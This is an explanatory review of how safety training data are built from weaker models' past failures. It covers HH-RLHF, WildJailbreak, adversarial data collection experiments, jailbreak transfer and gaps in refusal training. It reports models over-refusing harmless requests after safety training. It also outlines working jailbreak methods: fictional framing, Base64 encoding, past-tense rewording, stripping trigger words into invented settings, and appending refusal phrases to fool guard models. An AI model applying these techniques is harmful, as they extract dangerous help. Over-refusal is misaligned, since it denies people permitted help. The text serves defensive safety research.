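# Safety training data built from weaker models' failures, and what it misses

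## How past failures become safety training data

Safety training data are examples of harmful requests, harmful answers and misconduct by AI models, each paired with a label or a better answer. Developers of large language models use them to train a model to refuse harmful requests, to train separate classifiers that catch what the model lets through, and to test both before release. Many of the examples are records of real failures, in which someone got an earlier model to give an answer it should have withheld.

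Safety training data built from past failures describe what attackers did to earlier models, but the resulting defence has to work against later attackers and on more capable models. How well it works depends partly on how people made the data.

### One failure, three uses

The process usually starts with red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately attack a system to find its failures before others do. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how red-teamers usually draw out harmful answers, annotators label them, and developers reuse the results as benchmarks and training material.

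In an invented example, a café owner asks a chatbot for twenty fake customer reviews, and the chatbot declines. The owner then asks for a scene from a play in which an actor reads out twenty glowing reviews of a café with the same name and address as the owner's. The chatbot writes the scene, including the reviews. The second request is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. A red-teamer who found it would save the request and the answer, note which model failed, and add a label such as "consumer deception, fictional framing".

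A developer can now use the record for refusal training, which pairs harmful requests with refusals or safe answers. The developer pairs the play request with a new answer that declines to write the fake reviews and offers to draft a note asking real customers for feedback. Training on this pair alone might teach the model to avoid plays about cafés, so a careful developer also adds a similar but harmless request, such as one for a scene in which a food critic reads out a cruel review, and pairs it with the finished scene.

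The same record can also train a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers safe or unsafe. The bad answer goes in unchanged, labelled "unsafe", and the food critic's scene goes in as "safe". A misbehaviour classifier works similarly but detects misconduct by the model, such as deception, rather than by its user. Its training record might be a transcript containing a model's false claim that it sent an email.

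The developer can instead keep the play request out of training and include it in a test set for a new model months later. A person or program then judges whether the new answer contains usable fake reviews. This only works if no near copy of the request has entered the training data in the meantime.

### How developers score attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A detector's false negative rate is the share of bad cases it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Most detectors score each case and flag everything above a threshold, so moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case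 above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The numbers below are invented.

| Measure | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 200 harmful requests, 30 harmful answers | 15% |
| False negative rate | 100 harmful conversations, 20 missed | 20% |
| False positive rate | 9,900 harmless conversations, 495 flagged | 5% |
| AUROC | Bad cases score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4; harmless ones 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1; the bad case is higher in 11 of 12 pairs | 0.92 |

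In the table, 495 of the detector's 575 alarms are false. Harmful conversations are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Researchers therefore often fix that rate first, then measure how many harmful conversations the detector still catches. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed.

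A detector with a middling AUROC can be useless in practice. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), the guard model DuoGuard had an AUROC of 0.74 on one public test set, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the bad prompts also flagged 84% of the harmless ones. That comparison puts guard models at a disadvantage because it counted every prompt that looked like a jailbreak as bad, even those with no harmful intent.

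Attack success rates depend on someone's judgment of what counts as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight automated judges to score the same answers. On 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, one judge's labels gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and another's gave 7.7%, while a human annotator's gave 5.0%. The first judge missed mostly misinformation, including fake reviews, and the second flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none; most of the rest took theirs from earlier work or left it to the judge. Developers who reuse an old dataset therefore adopt its notion of harm along with its attacks.

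### HH-RLHF: paid workers against an early model

One of the most widely reused collections is HH-RLHF, from the AI developer Anthropic. The name stands for "helpful and harmless" and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the work in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot and, at each turn, pick the more harmful of two possible answers. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer. A second model learned from these choices to score answers, and the researchers used its scores to train the assistant.

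About 42,000 of the red-teaming comparisons came from the project's first model, which had only learned to behave as if prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Another 2,000 came from a version that generated several answers and kept the one with the best score. The later models, trained with reinforcement learning, contributed none. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the same red-teaming effort and reports that a model with only the prompt was about as easy to provoke as one with no safety measures. So nearly all the harmlessness data came from a model with hardly any defences.

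Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attacks, each with the attacker's own rating of its success from 0 to 4, and reported gaps in the data. The attackers were 324 US crowdworkers of unknown expertise, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some used a template to ask for an insulting word for one group after another. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic staff had found that the model would misbehave when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released set has no attacks of that type. Agreement on what counted as a successful attack was poor to fair.

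The "good" answers were a bigger problem. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had preferred as less harmful, and judged 11.8% of them acceptable. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had repeated the question, misunderstood it or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them because the alternative was worse. Three small, older models refused almost nothing before being trained on the full dataset. Afterwards they refused 44–63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16–34% of safe ones. One of the models refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 20% of those containing "older".

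Developers had still used the dataset to train more than 200 models by the time of the audit. Feng and colleagues, writing in May 2026, also took their guard model's prompts from it, though they generated new answers and used another model to label them. This replaced the bad answers, but the requests were still those crowdworkers wrote in or before 2022.

### WildJailbreak: tactics mined from ordinary chats

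*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, looked for attacks in public chatbot logs, written by users who had not been asked to break anything. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged and ran the prompts through Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these, then used GPT-4 to search the rest for those tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances, which fell into roughly 5,700 clusters. The tactics included hiding a harmful request in humour and putting a content warning in front of it. The mined prompts combined 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample of HH-RLHF prompts.

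The WildTeaming method then recombines the tactics. A language model rewrites a plain harmful request, such as the café owner's first message, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters discard rewrites that have lost the original intent. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers. The prompts are of four types: plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, and harmless prompts that resemble each of these two types.

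The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions plus 200,000 of these examples. On held-out jailbreaks made by the same method, the attack success rate was 1.7%, against 71.0% without any safety data. On an older, separate collection of human-written jailbreaks, it was 14.0%, against 66.0%. Both are large improvements, but the defence worked better on attacks made the same way as its training data. Without the harmless look-alikes, the model refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% when trained on the full mixture. A mixture of earlier public safety data, including HH-RLHF, barely helped, and 67.7% of the held-out jailbreaks still worked. *WildTeaming at Scale* attributes this to training on answers that people had preferred only in comparison with something worse, and the audit's figures make that explanation likely.

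WildJailbreak and its method soon went into other work:

- Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, used WildTeaming attacks, along with prompts from HH-RLHF, to train and test a guard model. Placed in front of a chatbot, it cut the attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) used the held-out prompts to test the Allen Institute's open models, with WildGuard as the judge. Version 3.1 of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answered safely on 71.7% of the harmful prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on 12.6%.
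- Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, cut the WildJailbreak attack success rate of two small Llama models from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%. Refusals of harmless look-alikes rose from 14–22% to 74–94%, and fell part of the way back once look-alikes joined the training mix.

The Olmo figures suggest that old attacks can stay useful, since tactics that users had invented by mid-2024 still worked on open models at the end of 2025. The judge was also trained on prompts made by the same method as the test, which shows how closely related these resources have become. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) raises a similar concern about detectors trained on WildGuard's data and tested on WildJailbreak, because both draw on the same chat log. It found only a modest drop in performance on 412 of the least similar prompts, so the shared source may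 inflate such scores less than one would fear.

### Three meanings of "weaker"

People who worry that safety data come from "weaker" sources can mean quite different things by it.

"Weaker" may mean that the model that failed was less capable than the one the data will protect. In HH-RLHF the weaker model was the barely defended first model, and in WildJailbreak it was Tulu2-7B, which decided which user prompts counted as jailbreaks. Such a filter can exclude attacks as well as let in easy ones. For example, a jailbreak written in a cipher that a small model cannot decode would probably have produced nonsense and been left out of the collection. Still, attacks collected using a weak model can work on a stronger one. Recombined WildTeaming tactics got harmful answers from the 2023 version of GPT-4 for 79.9% of the requests in a standard test.

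The attacker, rather than the model, may have been weak. A crowdworker paid per task has little reason to spend a day on one attack, and Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers could tell a correct answer about weapons or drug synthesis from a wrong one. Later attackers may be specialists, or strong models that can try thousands of variants. Attacks also change as people learn what no longer works.

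Finally, the past failures may have come from a narrower setting. An early experiment at Facebook isolates this effect. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would pass as safe, retrained the classifier on the successes, and repeated the cycle. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. Then the researchers let workers reply within a conversation, where a harmless-looking sentence can be offensive in context, and the score rose to 2.89. The workers had the same kind of skills as before and faced the best classifier so far, but the setting had changed. The equivalent change today is from chat to agents that run code and send messages, and chat-only safety data may prepare models poorly for it.

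Differences in the attacker, the model and the setting are all sources of distribution shift, a sudden or gradual change between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything in the training data in some respect that matters. The three factors can also vary independently. An expert who spends a week on an old chatbot produces data from a strong attacker, a weak model and a narrow setting, while a novice who stumbles on a fault in a new agent produces nearly the opposite.

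### Why developers reuse old failures anyway

Collecting new failures costs money. Anthropic paid most of its red-teamers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, or roughly $60,000 to $75,000 in wages for 38,961 attacks. That excludes the cost of review, and the rates are too low to hire chemists or security specialists. Labeling adds to the cost. For the WildGuard test set, three people judged each of 1,725 exchanges on three separate questions.

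Failures are also scarce in ordinary use. The larger of the two chat logs behind WildJailbreak holds about a million conversations and yielded 7,873 usable jailbreaks. New kinds of failure are even harder to collect. Feng and colleagues point out that a benchmark of them would not stay useful for long, because developers would probably train those failures out of the next generation of models.

Developers also use weaker models' failures because of timing. A developer needs refusal examples while a model is still in training and a working guard model on the day of release, before anyone has seen how the finished model fails in use. Bai and colleagues started with their least defended model because it was the only one they had at the beginning of the project.

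## Whether failures found in a weaker model help a stronger one

Developers who train a new model on an old model's failures assume that the two fail for similar reasons. The most direct tests of this assumption date from 2019 to 2021 and mostly use ordinary language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. The models are long obsolete, but the experiments are still useful because they varied the strength of the model that failed while keeping nearly everything else the same, which is hard to do with real attacks.

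All of them used model-in-the-loop collection. A person writes an example and immediately sees the model's response. If the model gets it right, the person tries again. If it fails, the researchers keep the example and train on it later. This is basically red-teaming, which developers now also automate by using language models as the attackers.

### Reading questions that beat three models

In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), workers read a short passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer in the text. They had to beat one of three models by writing a question it answered wrongly. The models were BiDAF, an older kind of neural network; BERT, which was much stronger; and RoBERTa, which was slightly stronger than BERT. All three were trained on SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions that people wrote without trying to beat a model. Workers succeeded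 59% of the time against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. The researchers collected 36,000 questions, 12,000 per model, for about $27,000.

They scored answers with F1, which here measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the right one. Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer, and recall is the share of the right answer's words that the model gave:

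F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the right answer is "New York" and the model outputs "New York City". Precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8, usually written as 80. During collection, any answer that scored above 40 counted as correct, including near misses like this one. A model's score on a whole test is its average F1 over the questions.

The researchers then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source and tested it on held-out questions. The table gives the average F1 over ten training runs.

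| RoBERTa's training questions | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on BiDAF's failures | Tested on BERT's failures | Tested on RoBERTa's failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF's failures | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT's failures | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa's failures | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

The main result, in the last column, is that RoBERTa learned about as much from BiDAF's failures as from its own, even though it was by far the better model at reading comprehension. On questions that RoBERTa had answered wrongly, it scored 39.9 after training on BiDAF's failures and 41.0 after training on its own, a gap smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

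The scores also fall along every row, because questions collected with a stronger model in the loop are harder. After training on BiDAF's failures, RoBERTa scored 64.3 on new questions that BiDAF had failed but only 39.9 on questions that RoBERTa had failed. The column compares training sets on a single test, so a weak model's failures can be nearly as good as any other training data and still leave most of the hard test unsolved. Non-expert humans scored 73.7 on that test.

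The old failures probably helped so much because the questions in all three new sets called for the same skills. Compared with SQuAD, they relied more on paraphrase, background knowledge and combining several facts, and less on finding a sentence that states the answer. The data were more useful to the stronger models than to BiDAF, which had produced them. BiDAF could not learn these skills from its own failures, and its score on them fell from 15.7 to 11.6 after training.

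Some of the gain comes from random variation between training runs. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the original SQuAD data alone, from a different random starting point, its score on the failures collected from the first run rose from 5.9 to 26.7. Many of those questions were hard for the first run but not for RoBERTa in general. The right baseline for the 39.9 is therefore between 22 and 27.

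The near tie also became less close when the researchers added the full SQuAD training set, which is closer to how developers work in practice. RoBERTa then scored 42.4 when trained with BiDAF's failures and 45.9 with its own. With all three sets of failures it reached 52.7, although it also had more data. That version scored 74.1 on BiDAF's failures, not far below the human score of 78.5, so the old questions were nearly useless as a test, though they still had some value as training data.

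### More rounds, and tests from elsewhere

The Facebook experiment on offensive messages, in which workers found each retrained classifier harder to fool, also shows how quickly old failures become less useful. Dinan and colleagues compared classifiers trained on these attacks with others trained on plain offensive messages, which people had written without trying to fool a classifier. On attacks from the third round, training on three rounds' worth of plain messages gave an F1 score of 13.7. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that were offensive with the share of offensive messages caught. Training on the first round of attacks alone gave 32.1, and training on all three rounds gave 59.9. The early attacks were more useful than three times as many plain messages, but they did not replace recent attacks.

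Profanity appeared in 2.6% of the first round's attacks and 1.2% of the third's, compared with about 18% of the plain messages. The later attacks also used the word "not" more often. Training on them changed the results on the original test, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors. The share of flagged comments that were actually offensive fell from 85% to 71%, while the share of offensive comments caught rose from 82% to 86%.

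Neither study could show whether the same workers would have written equally useful examples without trying to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to three groups, all using the same passages. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, another earned a bonus for each question that fooled a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model to fool. The researchers then built training sets of equal size and tested the models trained on them on two kinds of data.

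On the questions from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa scored 7 to 10 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT, a weaker model, than after training on ordinary ones. This is a second case of a weaker model's failures helping a stronger one.

On nine of twelve reading tests from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on failures, and on six of them the gap was more than ten percentage points. On a set of biomedical questions, for example, it got 35.1% exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on failures. The main exception was a test whose makers had also used a model in the loop. The failure training set was skewed because workers seeking a bonus had drifted towards the kinds of questions BERT got wrong, such as those about numbers, and away from questions about people and dates.

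Kaushik and colleagues also built training sets from all the questions that workers had written while trying to fool a model, including those that failed to. Models trained on these sets usually did better than models trained only on the successful questions, both on the *Beat the AI* questions and on the twelve outside tests. If the same pattern holds for jailbreaks, discarding the user prompts that had failed left useful material out of WildJailbreak.

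But a single round of data collection may be too short to show the benefits. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with twenty rounds. The model's task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. One group of workers wrote statements with no model to fool, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. Like Kaushik and colleagues, the researchers built on Dynabench, an online platform where people write examples against a live model.

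The experiment used only ten passages to keep it manageable. The trained models were tested on about 980 statements that researchers had written about the same passages without interacting with a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data worked best, which fits the findings of Kaushik and colleagues. After that, adding more ordinary data helped little, and the other two kinds overtook it. By round twenty, a model trained on data from the group with the updated opponent made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. A model trained on data from the group with the fixed opponent fell between the two.

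Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a newer model that wasn't used to collect the data, on each dataset. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed opponent and 85.8% with data from the updated one. The failures helped a model that hadn't made them, but updating the opponent gave a smaller advantage than it had for the original model. None of the data made a noticeable difference on two outside test sets, so the gains from twenty rounds of collection were apparently limited to the ten passages used.

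### When a jailbreak works on another model

Recent safety research is mostly about the narrower question of whether a jailbreak that worked on one model also works, unchanged, on another. Researchers call this transfer, and its success rate varies widely between attack methods. In a comparison from *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, the method that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

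Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why some jailbreaks that work on one model also work on another and some don't. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made from 33 attack methods and 313 harmful requests, on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and an automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful they were. A jailbreak's strength was its average score on the first model. It counted as a success on the second if at least one of that model's ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

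The researchers measured how similar two models were using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly inside its network, then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. The more similar the models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, but no highly similar pair had poor transfer. The pattern was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The link seems to be causal, since training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made jailbreaks transfer better between them.

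Developers have more reason to keep an old model's jailbreaks if they work reliably, rather than having worked once, and if the old model resembles the new one. A developer's own previous model is often a good source. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public red-teaming competition with 22 models, found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and that attacks that worked on well-defended models transferred best.

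A later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), measured that last effect using instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded in 44–81% of tries against the others, depending on the model. Of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25–64% worked on more vulnerable models.

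Attacks therefore transfer mostly from stronger models to weaker ones, so a weak model's failures tell us less about a strong model's weaknesses. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and participants could adapt a trick from one model to the next, which may inflate the transfer rates. These attacks were also hidden in documents, not typed by a user as jailbreaks. "Strong" here means well defended rather than capable. Across the 13 models, scores on a difficult science test had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to robustness.

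For security reasons, the competition's organisers published only 95 of the attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that had not worked on any closed model. The affected developers and two government institutes received much more. The policy is sensible, but it leaves outside researchers with the attacks least likely to work on a strong model.

Even between equally strong models, transfer is imperfect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,212 jailbreak prompts on small models that differed only in the random elements of pretraining, the initial training on general text. All the models had the same safety training, on data that included WildJailbreak. The researchers correlated how often each prompt got past one model with how often it got past another, so a correlation of 1 would mean full agreement on which prompts work best.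 Two models built on the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. For separate runs on the same data it was 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in only 27% of comparisons between separate runs.

Bartolo and colleagues saw the same effect when they retrained RoBERTa, and they suggested putting several models in the loop to reduce it. A collection filtered through a single model, as WildJailbreak's user prompts were, partly reflects that model's quirks. The practical loss may be modest, since the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from a separate run. Chang and colleagues tested no models above 1 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's much larger models is uncertain.

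### From reading tests to attackers

The reading experiments suggest that a weaker model's failures can be useful training data for a stronger model even when they are a poor test of it. With ordinary training, RoBERTa already scored 53.8 on BiDAF's failures, more than twice its score on its own failures. Training on BiDAF's failures still added almost 18 points on the questions RoBERTa did worst on. The competition differs in that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack taken from Qwen, while RoBERTa still got many of BiDAF's questions wrong. A model probably learns less from examples it already handles perfectly.

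The more serious difference is that an attacker chooses the test. In *Beat the AI*, the test questions stayed fixed while the researchers trained new models. Training on BiDAF's failures raised the share of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right from 11% to 29%. That is a large improvement for a reading system, but an attacker would use only the 71% that RoBERTa still didn't answer exactly right.

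Attackers can also keep trying, so a low average failure rate may offer little protection. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. In the Facebook study, workers could still sometimes fool a classifier retrained on earlier attacks.

The earlier experiments also used similar crowdworkers to write the examples for every model, so they provide some evidence about failures from a weaker model but none about failures found by weaker attackers. That gap matters most when the attacker is more capable than the model under attack. The closest evidence on a change of setting comes from the outside tests used by Kaushik and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues, where training on failures usually hurt performance or made no difference.

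A direct test for safety would train one copy of a strong model on jailbreaks collected from a weak model, and another copy on jailbreaks collected from the strong model itself. Attackers would then spend equal time trying to break each copy. Judging by the reading experiments, the two copies might well perform about equally on a fixed set of old jailbreaks, but those experiments are little help in predicting which copy would hold out longer against attackers who can invent new ones.

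## What refusal training learns from known attacks

How well old attacks prepare a model for new ones depends on what the model learns from them. In refusal training, it learns whatever the harmful requests have in common. They share a harmful purpose, but they may also share blunt wording and a few stock phrases. A model that has learned to recognise the purpose can refuse an attack unlike any in its training data, while one that has learned the wording will miss that attack and also refuse harmless requests that sound similar to the harmful ones.

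### Harm and the words around it

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how readily models learn to refuse the harmless wording that surrounds a harmful request. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each request in a safety dataset and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely.

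An "uncensored" version of a small Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on the harmful originals and their refusals, it refused all of them. Even when harmless instructions had 80% of the weight in training, the model refused 71%. It refused 45% of looser paraphrases that left out some details, so refusals became less common as the wording differed more from the training data.

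Harmless training examples reduced needless refusals much more when they resembled the harmful ones. After training that included about 22,000 general instructions, the model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. With 248 harmless requests based on the cleaned-up ones instead, it refused 1%. But the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests also rose, from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, a crude method, but WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes had a similar effect.

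*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) looks for such shortcuts in models that are already safety-trained. It scores each word of a harmful request by how much the word shifts the model's probability of refusing, and treats the highest-scoring words as possible shortcuts.

Guard models can learn to treat a refusal phrase as a sign that an answer is harmless. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that answers to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data are almost always labelled "harmless" if they contain such a phrase. Adding one to a harmful answer could make a guard model label it harmless. This also worked on guard models from Meta and Alibaba, whose training data are not public.

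### Abilities that outrun safety training

A language model learns from an enormous range of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. It can therefore handle kinds of input for which that training included no refusals. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this mismatched generalisation and distinguished it from competing objectives, where an attacker exploits a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe, for instance by forbidding the usual ways of declining.

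The clearest example of mismatched generalisation in "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The paper tested 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding.

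A collection of GPT-3.5's failures would therefore have given almost no sign of this weakness in GPT-4. One popular role-play attack worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 was not safer overall. A longer context can create a similar gap, because some attacks fill a single prompt with more examples of an assistant complying than a model with a short context could read.

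Training against one type of attack did not help much with the others. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack. It even refused a harmless request presented the same way. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested got a harmful answer from it. The strongest attacks combined several simple ones.

Wei and colleagues concluded that a larger model would not solve the problem, because each new ability gives attackers another possible method. Safety mechanisms would have to be as sophisticated as the model. For example, a guard model that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it. Their evidence for the cause is indirect because they had no access to the companies' training data. They also counted any on-topic answer as harmful, without scoring its accuracy.

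### Questions about the past

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found a gap in safety training that involves ordinary English grammar rather than an unusual encoding. They took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them in the past tense, so that a request for instructions became a question about how people used to do the same thing. They tried 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the answers harmful.

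As judged by GPT-4, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the past-tense ones. A single past-tense rewrite worked for 57% of requests, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B. Future-tense rewrites worked less well, at 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude. A second, stricter judge put the past-tense rates at 65% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude and 9% for Llama.

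Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried an older, known attack that adds an optimised string of nonsense to a request. According to the stricter judge, strings made using another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to the newer GPT-4o. The new attack, which puts requests in the past tense, worked more often on GPT-4o (65%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (47%).

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They varied the share of refusals by changing the number of ordinary conversations in the training data.

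| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success rate | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

After fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the models refused harmful requests in the past tense about as reliably as in the present tense, including requests that were not in the training data. The models also refused more harmless requests, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve this trade-off. They tested the fine-tuned models only on present- and past-tense requests, so the models may have learned only to refuse one more kind of wording.

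The gaps a model will have are also hard to guess. Earlier studies found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, even though switching languages seems to people like a much bigger change than switching tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but need distinct representations for different tenses, though they did not test this explanation.

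### Requests without the trigger words

The past-tense attack worked less well on topics such as harassment and disinformation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected that these requests contain more words that mark them as harmful. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) studied such words in two widely used test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench.

Golchin and Wetter first listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the two sets combined. Many were what they call triggering cues, which are either openly negative, like "steal", or suspicious in context, like "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely describe their plans so bluntly. The lists don't show what share of the requests contain one of these phrases.

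To find near-duplicates, the researchers converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared every pair within a set, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to another at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with duplicates making up 16% of its requests at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems. Duplicates can distort a safety score because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others too.

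After removing the near-duplicates, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite the remaining requests, guided by eight handwritten examples. It replaced the triggering cues with neutral words and moved real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game world, while keeping the details. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and practical in the real world. If a rewrite failed, GPT-5.1 wrote another using the failed versions as feedback. Golchin and Wetter also tested a third set, StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the method. The table gives the average attack success rate across ten models.

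| Test set | Original requests | First rewrite | Final rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% | 91.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% | 98.0% |

By the final rewrite, the rate was between 90% and 100% for every model on every test set. On AdvBench, it rose from 1.9% to 95.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The first rewrite is better evidence of how wording affects the rate, since later results also depend on the attacker's persistence.

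### Did the rewritten requests keep the same harm?

The scoring gives some reason to think so. The judge compared each answer with the original harmful purpose and was supposed to rate it as safer if it no longer served that purpose. The original requests only had to get an unsafe answer, so the rewritten ones faced a stricter test. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, but three human experts also rated 100 of the answers. The judge matched the experts' majority rating on safety in 90% of cases and on practicality in 94%, more often than the experts agreed with one another.

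However, the experts rated only the answers, not whether each rewritten request still expressed the original purpose. The rewriting also added a fictional setting, a well-known jailbreak tactic, while removing the trigger words. Golchin and Wetter did not test neutral wording without the fictional setting, so the success rates don't isolate the effect of removing the trigger words.

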